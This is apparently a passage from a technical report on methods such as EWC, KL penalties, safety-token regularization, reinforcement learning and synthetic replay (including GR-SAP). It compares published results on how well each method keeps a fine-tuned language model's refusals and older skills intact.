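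With more weights, the error can be much larger. If n equally important weights affect the output in the same way and all move by the same amount, the true damage is n times the diagonal estimate. This may apply to refusals, because Guo and colleagues found much of their sensitivity concentrated in a single direction. If that direction combines many weights, a diagonal estimate includes each weight's separate effect but omits the added damage when they move together.

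Storing the whole Fisher matrix is impossible for a large model, but it can be approximated. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps a single dominant direction instead of the diagonal. This works for diffusion models, which are mainly used to generate images, because one direction captures nearly all of their Fisher matrix. Language models have several important directions, so they would presumably need to keep more than one.

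Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their own estimates of which weights matter. They trained a network to play an Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights estimated to be unimportant did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values did contain some information about importance. But noise restricted to changes that, according to the Fisher values, should have had no effect did just as much damage as noise concentrated on the unimportant weights. The team concluded that the estimates were too confident about which weights didn't matter.

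The estimates also describe only the starting point. If the old loss were quadratic, its curvature would stay the same as the weights moved. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary continued pretraining lowered the Fisher values of the weights that had been most important, while those of unimportant weights hardly changed. Guo and colleagues found instead that the peak sensitivity of refusals rose sharply during harmless fine-tuning. Some of that rise may come from their use of an empirical Fisher, which grows automatically as a model becomes less certain of its refusals. Still, both results fit the curvature theory's prediction that importance values need updating during training. A firm would have to update them carefully, because values taken from a model that has already begun to forget may no longer describe the behaviour the firm wants to keep.

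### How much the importance values add

The strongest evidence that EWC works better than a uniform penalty comes from small networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it again on the same images with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way. A uniform penalty reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn the second task. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on such tasks, though the network learns new ones slightly less well.

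Uniform penalties have done better in language models. Bansal and Sanghavi trained OLMo-1B, an early open model, on maths problems. Without a penalty, its average score on older skills fell from 29.5% to 23.6%, while its maths score rose from 1.6% to 29.5%. With a uniform penalty, it scored 27.3% on the older skills and 28.4% in maths. LoRA preserved slightly more of the older skills (28.2%) but reached only 20.2% in maths. A uniform penalty needs no data beyond the new task's, so it is the natural baseline for any version of EWC that uses proxy data.

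Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Since they had no access to the pretraining data, they computed the Fisher on a sample of the known facts:

| Method | Old facts kept | New facts learned |
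|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Uniform penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC, best balance | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| EWC, stronger penalty | 86.9% | 44.4% |

The proxy data was about as good as a firm could hope for, because it contained the same kinds of facts as the test. Even so, the Fisher values improved on a uniform penalty by only 1.7 points, and a stronger penalty mostly stopped the model from learning. LaLoRA's mild setting gave a similar result. Neither experiment measured refusals, and importance values might help more with preserving those if they depend on a small part of the network.

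EWC also uses a lot of memory because it stores the old weights and the Fisher values alongside the current weights. At two bytes per number, this adds 32 gigabytes to ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model. A uniform penalty doesn't need the Fisher values but still needs the old weights. Bansal and Sanghavi couldn't run even that on an 8-billion-weight model, because their training software made it difficult to keep both the old and current weights available. Applying the penalty only to a LoRA adapter, as LaLoRA does, largely removes this problem.

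A more fundamental limitation is that EWC controls behaviour indirectly, by penalising how far each weight moves. Kaplan and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. With that penalty, the model retained 90.8% of the old facts and learned 93.4% of the new ones, a much better balance than with any of their penalties on the weights.

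## Does a KL penalty toward the old model protect behaviour the new data never tests?

A KL penalty limits changes in the model's outputs and otherwise lets the weights move freely. The loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · KL(p_old ‖ p_θ)

where p_old is the aligned checkpoint, p_θ is the model in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model writes one token at a time, so in practice the divergence is an average over all the tokens in the training text. With a LoRA adapter, each training step works like this:

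1. Take a batch of the firm's questions and answers.
2. Switch the adapter off and run the batch through the network. This gives the aligned checkpoint's probability for every possible next token at every position.
3. Switch the adapter on and run the same batch again to get the current model's probabilities.
4. Compute the SFT loss from the second set of probabilities, and the divergence by comparing the two sets.
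5. Multiply the divergence by λ, add it to the SFT loss, and update the adapter.

With adapter fine-tuning, one copy of the network is enough, because switching off the adapter restores the old model. Full fine-tuning needs a second copy, which takes another 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. A firm could instead compute the old model's probabilities once and store them, since its training text doesn't change. But running the old model again is usually easier, because the stored probabilities take up so much space. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the full probabilities for a million tokens of text would take up about 256 gigabytes.

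The loss, including the KL penalty, is computed only on the firm's own questions. If those are about contracts, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to requests for bomb recipes. The penalty protects refusals only if keeping the new model close to the old one on contract questions also keeps it close on those requests. That is plausible, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, but it isn't guaranteed.

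### A compromise at every token

Suppose the firm's answer continues with a token to which the old model gave a probability of 10%. Plain SFT pushes that probability toward 100%. With the penalty, the loss at this position is lowest when the new probability is

q = (1 + 0.1λ) / (1 + λ)

The best probability for the firm's answer is 92% for λ = 0.1, 55% for λ = 1 and 18% for λ = 10. Across the whole vocabulary, the best prediction is likewise a weighted average of the firm's answer and the old model's prediction. A KL penalty in this direction is therefore equivalent to distillation from the old checkpoint on the new task's text.

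The KL penalty holds back the changes the firm wants as well as the ones it doesn't. If the old model misread a type of clause, the penalty pulls the new model back toward that misreading. The penalty is most useful when several solutions fit the training data, because it favours those that change the outputs least.

### Image classifiers with no old photographs

The idea predates chat models. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach image classifiers new categories without using the original training photographs. They ran each new image through the old network and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old labels. Then they trained the network to predict the new labels while keeping its probabilities for the old ones close to those on record. (The version that Alssum and colleagues tested on language models matches internal states instead.)

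Li and Hoiem also trained networks on the old and new photographs together, which shows how much forgetting was avoidable. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost on the old task:

| Old task | New task | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Old photographs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | Similar objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Bird species | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
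| Objects (ImageNet) | Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

The method prevented about half of the loss in the first two cases, but only about a quarter when the new images were digits. You can learn little about how a network tells a dog from a lorry from its response to a handwritten 7. Including the old photographs prevented almost all of the loss, so the network could do both tasks but lacked images that would exercise the old one. Contract questions are probably closer to harmful requests than digits are to dogs, since both are questions to an assistant, but a firm should still worry about this kind of gap between the new data and the old behaviour.

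Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, got better results by matching the network's internal features. Their method, LDIFS, minimises

L_task + λ · average of ‖Φ_new(x) − Φ_old(x)‖²

where x is an image from the new task and Φ joins together features from several layers. Matching only the last layer did not work well. When the team trained CLIP, a model that links images to text, on satellite photographs, its features also stayed close to the old ones on everyday objects and traffic signs, although the penalty never used such images.

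Ordinary training of CLIP on house numbers lowered its accuracy on eight other datasets by an average of 11.1 points. A penalty on weight changes reduced this drop to 2.8 points, and LDIFS reduced it to 0.7. Accuracy on the house numbers was 97.3% with ordinary training, 96.5% with the weight penalty and 97.0% with LDIFS. With handwritten digits, where Learning without Forgetting had struggled, LDIFS raised average accuracy on the other datasets by 1.8 points.

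However, Mukhoti and colleagues measured forgetting by training a new classifier on the frozen features for each of the other datasets. This tests whether the features still contain the information, but not whether the model still uses it. The difference is crucial for refusals, because Lee and colleagues could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the hidden states of models that had almost stopped refusing. A penalty on hidden states could therefore preserve that signal without preserving refusals.

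### Holding a few words in place

Safety token regularization is a much narrower penalty. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, chose words that chat models often use to refuse: "I", "cannot" and "can't". At every position in the training text, they penalised changes in the logits of one or more of these words. (A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.) The penalty is

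λ · Σ (ℓ_old − ℓ_new)²

where ℓ is a logit and the sum runs over the chosen tokens. The procedure uses the same two passes as a KL penalty, and each training step took 581 milliseconds, compared with 435 for plain LoRA.

Bach and Tran trained two Llama chat models on Alpaca's everyday instructions. With a rank-32 adapter, Llama 2 answered 31.7% of harmful requests after plain LoRA and none when they added a penalty to keep the logit of "I" steady. Llama 3.1 answered 14.5% after plain LoRA and 1.5% with the penalty, compared with 1.4% before training. In a separate comparison, the penalty raised the loss on unseen Alpaca examples only from 0.79 to 0.80, or to 0.81 at double strength.

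It isn't obvious why this works, because the penalty doesn't stop the logits of other tokens from rising. Suppose a model chooses between two first tokens, "I" with a logit of 10 and "Sure" with a logit of 6. It starts its response with "I" 98% of the time. If training raises the logit of "Sure" to 12 and leaves "I" at 10, the model starts with "I" only 12% of the time, although the penalty is still zero.

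In one experiment, using randomly chosen tokens also improved safety, even though those tokens had nothing to do with refusing. All the logits come from the same final hidden state, so fixing a few of them also restricts what else can change. The method may therefore work partly by limiting drift in general. Bach and Tran say the mechanism remains uncertain.

The refusal tests also don't measure over-refusal. After training on 100 harmful examples with the logits of both "I" and "cannot" held steady, a Llama 3 model answered 4.0% of harmful requests, down from 12.7% before any training. The method therefore made the model more cautious than it was at the start instead of only preserving its old behaviour, and it may also have made the model refuse more harmless requests.

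### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting elsewhere?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best reason to think that a penalty on new prompts can protect old skills. They trained the chat version of Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. The SFT answers for maths and science came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

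The team trained dozens of models with different settings and tested their old skills on six benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. None of the six tested refusals. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old skills hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT could reach similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old skills, especially in maths. With SFT on the science questions, the trade-off was much the same for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

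Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, measured on the new task's prompts. They did most of this work on a toy problem, using a small network that had learned to classify clothes and to tell odd from even digits. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for:

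| Measure of change | R² in the toy problem |
|---|---|
| KL from old to new | 0.96 |
| KL from new to old | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

In the language models, the R² for KL from old to new was 0.71, still a strong relationship. The poor result for Fisher-scaled weight changes is also evidence against EWC, at least in this small network.

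A correlation doesn't prove that a KL penalty would reduce forgetting, because a high learning rate, for example, could increase both divergence and forgetting. The toy problem allowed a more direct test. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so there were many ways to label the training images correctly. Suppose the old network, shown a 4, gives the five even labels these probabilities:

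| | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Divergence from new to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 10% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Nearest correct labelling | 17% | 17% | 50% | 8% | 8% | 0.51 nats |
| Every even digit labelled 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.30 nats |

The old network puts the remaining 40% of its probability on odd labels. Both new labellings are completely correct, but the first only removes the wrong answers and scales up the probabilities of the right ones.

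Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labelling closest to the old model's answers for every image and used it for SFT. Training on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So SFT need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its training answers are close to what the old model would have said. Nobody can calculate such labels for real questions about contracts, which have far too many possible correct answers.

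### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close

Reinforcement learning gets near the oracle without any such calculation, because the model learns from its own correct answers. If a model has three good ways to explain a clause, RL can strengthen all three. SFT on a lawyer's text pushes the model toward a fourth, along with the lawyer's style and sentence length, even if one of the model's own explanations was just as good.

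The simplest version of this process samples many answers and discards the wrong ones. Of all distributions that contain only correct answers, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the new distribution to the old model's. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, also converges to the nearest fully correct solution if rewards are either 0 or 1 and the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical form. Neural networks don't generally have that form, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome.

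Reinforcement learning might also forget less because it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers, which SFT never does. The team tested this on the science questions. A version of reinforcement learning that learned only from the model's correct answers still forgot little, while a method that used wrong answers but took its examples from a fixed dataset forgot about as much as SFT. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the use of wrong ones.

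This approach can't teach a model a correct answer that it never produces. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of those answers is correct is 47%. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%. A firm that wants to teach facts from its own case files, which the model has never seen, will need to supply them some other way.

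### Exceptions to the rule

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen chat models with up to 8 billion weights. The skills they used to measure forgetting included responses to harmful requests. For the two larger models, the results in percentage points were:

| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain on new task | RL: loss elsewhere |
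|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The effect on ordinary conversation was also large. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, Llama's original win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6%. After training on number puzzles, it was 0.0% with SFT and 42.0% with reinforcement learning.

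These runs included a small KL penalty, but it wasn't the main reason for the difference. When Chen and colleagues switched it off, learning and forgetting hardly changed, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage by treating KL divergence as the distance between the model and an ideal model that has both the old and the new skills. SFT reduces the divergence from the ideal to the model, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reduces the divergence from the model to the ideal. The first direction penalises a model for missing anything in the ideal. This might make SFT better at keeping old skills if its training data included them, but that data contains examples of only the new skill.

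They illustrated this with simple bell curves. When the model was a single curve, SFT did forget slightly less. Learning the new skill reduced the model's overlap with the old one by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. They then used two curves, one for old skills and one that could move toward the new skill. SFT took probability away from the old curve, reducing the overlap by 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new skill was very far from anything the model already did.

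Their measurements give less support to KL as a universal predictor. Across all models, methods and tasks, forgetting had a correlation of 0.52 with KL from old to new, so a linear fit has an R² of only 0.27. After reinforcement learning on number puzzles, a small Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 but no loss of other skills. A small Qwen model lost 14.0 points after SFT on general knowledge, with a divergence of only 3.0. Comparisons across tasks may be unfair if some tasks have longer answers, but KL also failed to rank forgetting correctly within tasks. In the same Qwen model, SFT on a larger model's answers produced a larger divergence (9.2) but a smaller loss (11.9 points).

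The SFT run with the 14.0-point loss used correct answers that the model itself had written before training. By Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, this data should be nearly ideal, because it comes from sampling the old model and discarding the wrong answers. But a few samples per question only roughly represent all the answers the old model might give, and repeated training on them can still move the model a long way. Training another small model, Llama 1B, on its own answers to the number puzzles led to a divergence of 796.7.

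Chen and colleagues found that a practical remedy is to generate a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data and use the correct ones for SFT. This reached accuracy similar to or better than ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. A firm that extracts dates or classifies documents could do this by checking the model's answers against its own records, but the method would be harder to apply to open-ended legal advice.

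Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, argues that the amount of drift matters less than where training takes place. A "state" here means a prompt plus the answer so far, which comes from a file in SFT and from the model itself in on-policy training. Nie trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights on school maths and tested what it retained on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions:

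| Training | Maths score | Drift | Share of old scores retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | – | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 0.0096 | 100.1% |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 0.0109 | 82.6% |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6% | 0.0109 | 95.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 0.0110 | 99.0% |

The last three runs drifted almost equally far but retained very different amounts. This doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, because Nie measured drift by comparing the words in the models' answers, not by KL divergence. Two models can use similar words and still reach different answers. The runs also used only one small model and one task, so the differences may depend on details of the setup.

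The mild SFT run may matter more to a firm because it learned more maths than reinforcement learning did, with no measurable forgetting. SFT's bad reputation comes partly from aggressive settings, so a lower learning rate is worth trying before anything more complicated. It won't always be enough, though. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a lower rate reduced forgetting but stopped SFT from reaching the same accuracy on the new task.

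### Refusals after training on checkable answers

Chen and colleagues averaged their results on harmful requests with those from other tests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested safety separately in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, using five sets of harmful requests and a classifier to judge the answers. Reinforcement learning on maths or code lowered the harmful-response rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while SFT raised it by 24.8.

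The averages make reinforcement learning look safer than it was for well-aligned models. These are the harmful-response rates on the largest of the five sets, which had 1,000 requests:

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | RL on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B chat | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
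| Qwen2.5-7B chat | RL on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | RL on maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The large improvements came from a maths model that already answered most harmful requests before the training. All three chat models trained with reinforcement learning became somewhat worse on this set, though two of the changes were small. Their results on the other four sets were mixed. SFT still did much more damage to the 32-billion-parameter model, but the two SFT models came from other research groups, which had trained them on their own data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

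Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect safety to survive. In their model, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the old probability of each line of reasoning by exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success. If success is unrelated to safety, this favours neither safe nor unsafe lines of reasoning, so average safety stays the same.

This argument doesn't settle what happens on prompts outside the training data. The theorem describes the best response to each prompt the loss covers, so if those prompts are all maths problems, it doesn't apply to harmful requests.

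### Extending the penalty beyond the new task

A firm can close this gap by adding proxy prompts to each batch. It would apply both the SFT loss and the KL penalty to its own examples, but only the KL penalty to a separate set of harmful and harmless requests. The old model supplies the probabilities to match, including those for its refusals, so nobody has to write new answers by hand. The loss then directly penalises departures from the old behaviour on these requests, though the method is no longer strictly data-free.

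A KL penalty protects untested behaviour only to the extent that the chosen prompts represent the behaviour that matters. *Selective Generalization*, which compares a KL penalty with six other methods, found that mixing a limited set of alignment examples into the training data did not prevent wider misalignment, and that giving those examples more weight reduced performance on the new task. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* also tests penalties on KL divergence and hidden features to prevent such misalignment.

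Developers who have the original data can combine a KL penalty with replay. OpenAI did this when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. It used a KL penalty during reinforcement learning and mixed in updates on pretraining text to limit drops in performance on public benchmarks.

Contaminated data makes the strength of the penalty hard to choose. At λ = 1, the model learns less from harmful examples, but also less from good ones. Bach and Tran used larger values of λ for data they knew to be risky and only 0.1 for reasoning problems. A firm that doesn't know about the bad examples in its support logs has no reason to pick a larger value.

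The protection also lasts only while the penalty is in use. The finished model has no built-in tendency to stay near the old one, so another round of SFT without the penalty can move it away. A firm that updates its model every few months would have to apply the penalty each time and measure the divergence from the original aligned checkpoint. If it used the latest version as the reference, small shifts away from the original behaviour could add up across updates.

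A firm can test whether a penalty on contract questions protects other behaviour by also measuring the KL divergence on a held-out set of harmful requests. If raising λ reduces the divergence on contracts but not on these requests, the penalty is slowing learning of the new task without protecting refusals.

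## Can the model write its own replacement for the missing data?

A language model can write examples of its own behaviour, so a firm with the aligned checkpoint can make a substitute for the original data. This is called synthetic replay, and it has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that elicit the behaviour to keep, either from a public dataset or from the model itself.
2. Let the aligned checkpoint answer them before any fine-tuning.
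3. Remove duplicates, broken text and answers that aren't worth keeping.
4. Mix the remaining prompts and answers with the new task's examples and run ordinary SFT on the mixture.

Synthetic replay is closely related to a KL penalty, as Bansal and Sanghavi show. If x is a complete text sampled from the old model, the divergence from old to new is

KL(p_old ‖ p_θ) = E[log p_old(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)]

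where both averages run over the old model's texts. The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, so training can change only the second, which is the ordinary loss on the sampled texts. Training on those texts therefore lowers an estimate of the divergence. The estimate is noisier than a KL penalty's, because each position supplies one sampled token instead of the old model's full set of probabilities. In return, the firm doesn't need the old model during training.

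### Early replay still needed a few real examples

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, trained Llama 2 models on five tasks in a row, including summarisation and translation. To rehearse an earlier task, they showed the base model two examples from that task and had the model write a new one. They used the base model because fine-tuning on specific tasks tends to make a model worse at continuing a pattern of examples. The latest fine-tuned model then rewrote the answer in each new example. They sorted the results into 20 clusters and kept the most typical examples from each.

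For the chat version of Llama 2, the average score (based on word overlap with reference answers) was 32.3 without replay, 50.5 when the team replayed a random tenth of the real data, and 52.6 when it replayed the synthetic examples. Training on all five tasks at once gave 52.8, so replay prevented almost all the forgetting. But the examples shown to the base model came from 1% of the real data, or about 20 per task. Our firm has none of the real data, though Huang and colleagues suggest that people could write similar examples by hand.

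### Prompts from an empty chat

A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible user question. They then put each question to the model and recorded its answer. The method needs no real examples or list of topics, and it cost between $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand conversations.

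Xu and colleagues wanted data for training base models, not for preventing forgetting, but their results show which skills such data covers. An 8-billion-parameter base model trained on 300,000 of these conversations did slightly better than Meta's own chat version on AlpacaEval 2, but it solved only 47.9% of school maths problems, against 71.7% for Meta's. More than half of the sampled questions were requests for information, and few required reasoning. Adding 150,000 examples of maths, code and reasoning raised the maths score to 63.1%.

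Refusals are even rarer. A safety classifier found potentially harmful requests or answers in less than 1% of the data. If our firm added 300 of these conversations to its own few thousand examples, it could expect fewer than three to include a potentially harmful request or answer.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, measured how closely such samples resemble the real data. They drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and searched the model's 939,000 SFT examples for the one closest in meaning to each. Many samples were close copies. One had the same arithmetic question and correct answer as the original, with only the wrong options changed. But coverage was uneven, and the model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar text appeared earlier in its training or if the SFT data contained several versions of it.

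The team then trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, after filtering them with Google's Gemini 2.5:

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

Barbero and colleagues suspect that the extracted data has too few examples of the precise instructions that IFEval tests. A firm that relied on this kind of sampling might preserve the model's general knowledge but lose much of its ability to keep to a word limit.

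Extracted data can also be used to rehearse reinforcement learning. The team trained a Qwen model on 57,000 maths questions, then sampled questions and answers from it. When they used reinforcement learning to train a fresh base model on these samples, it gained most of the first model's improvement on four maths benchmarks.

### How well replay preserves general skills

In their maths experiment with OLMo-1B, Bansal and Sanghavi also compared several sources of replay data, including the model's real pretraining text:

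| Added to the maths data | Old skills | New maths skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Old model's answers to the same maths questions | 25.1% | 19.7% |
| Real pretraining text | 24.7% | 15.1% |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| The same, but only a tenth as much as the maths data | 27.6% | 28.4% |

Replaying the model's own text kept performance on the old skills closest to its original 29.5%. It worked better than replaying the real pretraining data, perhaps because the real data is noisier. Using the old model's answers to the new task's questions worked badly because the mixture then contained two conflicting answers to each question, and the old model's were often wrong. A firm should draw its replay prompts from outside the new task.

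They also trained a reasoning model on medical questions. Its score on competition maths fell from 45.0% to 35.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 51.7% with replay, which added text that the model had written without a prompt. Replay also improved the medical scores, from 48.1% to 52.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning roughly halved how often the model corrected itself while answering medical questions, and replay mostly restored the rate. Replay helped much less on graduate-level science questions, where the score fell from 49.0% to 43.4% without it and to 44.4% with it.

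Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to reconstruct a whole general instruction set. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Llama-3-70B-Instruct by giving it an empty user turn. Llama, GPT-4 and a large Qwen model each wrote three answers to every prompt and scored all nine, and Ding and Wang kept the best. The final training mixture was 83% general data and 17% medical data.

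The model averaged 39.2 on four general benchmarks, compared with 39.0 before training. Replacing the reconstructed instruction set with public ones gave averages between 35.9 and 38.8. Using a single unfiltered answer from Llama to each prompt still gave 38.8, equal to the best public set, so much of the benefit came from the prompts. In the full method, Llama also learns from other models' answers, so the method doesn't strictly preserve Llama's behaviour.

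This comparison covers neither refusals nor medical skill, so it doesn't show how much learning such a large share of replay displaced. Matching its proportions would also take a lot of data for our firm, about 14,600 general examples for 3,000 of its own.

Synthetic replay can be useful even when the original data is available. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the published post-training data of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, with text generated by the unmodified model. The synthetic text let the developers target particular skills, such as conversation and reasoning.

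### Replay aimed at refusals

GR-SAP, the method of Fang and colleagues, has the model write the harmful requests that ordinary sampling rarely produces. Their theory divides the mismatch between synthetic and original data into two parts. Suppose the original data contains prompt x with probability D(x) and answer y to that prompt with probability μ(y | x). The synthetic data has prompts from another distribution, D̂(x), and answers from the aligned model, p_old(y | x). The divergence from the original data to the synthetic data is

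Σ D(x) μ(y | x) · ln [ D(x) μ(y | x) / ( D̂(x) p_old(y | x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all prompts and answers. The logarithm of the product splits into ln(D/D̂) and ln(μ/p_old). The first of these doesn't depend on the answer, and the answer probabilities for each prompt add up to 1, so the sum becomes

KL(D ‖ D̂) + average over original prompts of KL(μ ‖ p_old)

The first term measures the mismatch in prompts and the second measures the mismatch in answers. For example, suppose half of the original prompts were about fraud and half about self-harm, but 90% of the synthetic prompts are about fraud and 10% about self-harm. If the two sets differ only in this way, the prompt term is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats. If there were no synthetic prompts about self-harm, the prompt term would be infinite, however good the answers about fraud were.

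Fang and colleagues argue that both terms are small. The answer term should be small because alignment trained the model to reproduce the original answers. This is less certain if the model went through preference training or reinforcement learning after SFT, but in that case its current answers are a better record of the behaviour to keep than the old SFT examples.

The evidence on prompts is weaker. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the synthetic prompts scored 0.46 against OLMo 2's original safety data, and the synthetic answers scored 0.65. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.29 for prompts and 0.24 for answers. The synthetic data is clearly the closest substitute, but at 0.46 its prompts could still differ a lot from the originals.

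To build the data, the team listed 38 safety topics, such as theft, privacy violations and hate speech, and sampled 512 requests per topic from the model. They removed near-duplicates, requests that strayed from the topic, and text that was unusually predictable or unpredictable, as measured by a small language model. The aligned model then answered the remaining requests. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, flagged unsafe answers. The team replaced each of these with a refusal, which they generated by repeating the request with an instruction to refuse it. The process took about 13 minutes on one H100 processor.

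They tested four chat models on five tasks: two sets of maths problems, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical exam questions. Synthetic data made up 10% of each training set, or about 717 of 7,168 examples for the maths tasks. When enough flagged requests were available, half of the synthetic examples had rewritten answers.

For comparison, the team mixed in the same proportion of two public safety datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails, after removing answers labelled unsafe. For OLMo 2, they also tried the original safety data. These are the average harmful-response rates over the five tasks:

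| Model | Before fine-tuning | Task data only | With AEGIS | With BeaverTails | With original data | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | – | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | – | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | – | 13.68% |

BeaverTails left three of the four models much less safe than training on the task alone did, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy or low-quality examples. A publisher's description of a dataset as safety data therefore doesn't guarantee that it will protect refusals. AEGIS did better than BeaverTails and slightly beat GR-SAP on Mistral, but it made OLMo 2 less safe.

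GR-SAP usually changed accuracy on the new task by less than a percentage point. The main exception was Mistral, whose accuracy on WinoGrande, the pronoun task, fell from 82.4% to 73.1%. The standard deviation over three runs was 8.5 points, so one bad run could explain much of the drop. Mistral's accuracy on medical questions also fell, from 56.9% to 52.7%. Training seems to have been less stable for this model when its refusals were changing a lot.

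More replay did not always make the model safer. When the team trained Llama 3 on maths, its harmful-response rate on one test set was 0.9% with 10% synthetic data but 8.1% with 30%. They suggest that the extra data adds noise. Another possibility is that there were too few rewritten refusals to maintain their share of a larger replay set, since the model had answered only a small minority of the synthetic requests unsafely.

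### Preserving refusals or adding new ones

GR-SAP did more than preserve the original behaviour of Llama 3 and Mistral, because both ended up with lower harmful-response rates than they had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3's rate from 3.73% to 6.28%. Perfect preservation would have returned it to 3.73%, but GR-SAP lowered it to 0.58%. On Mistral, about three quarters of the reduction was below the model's original rate.

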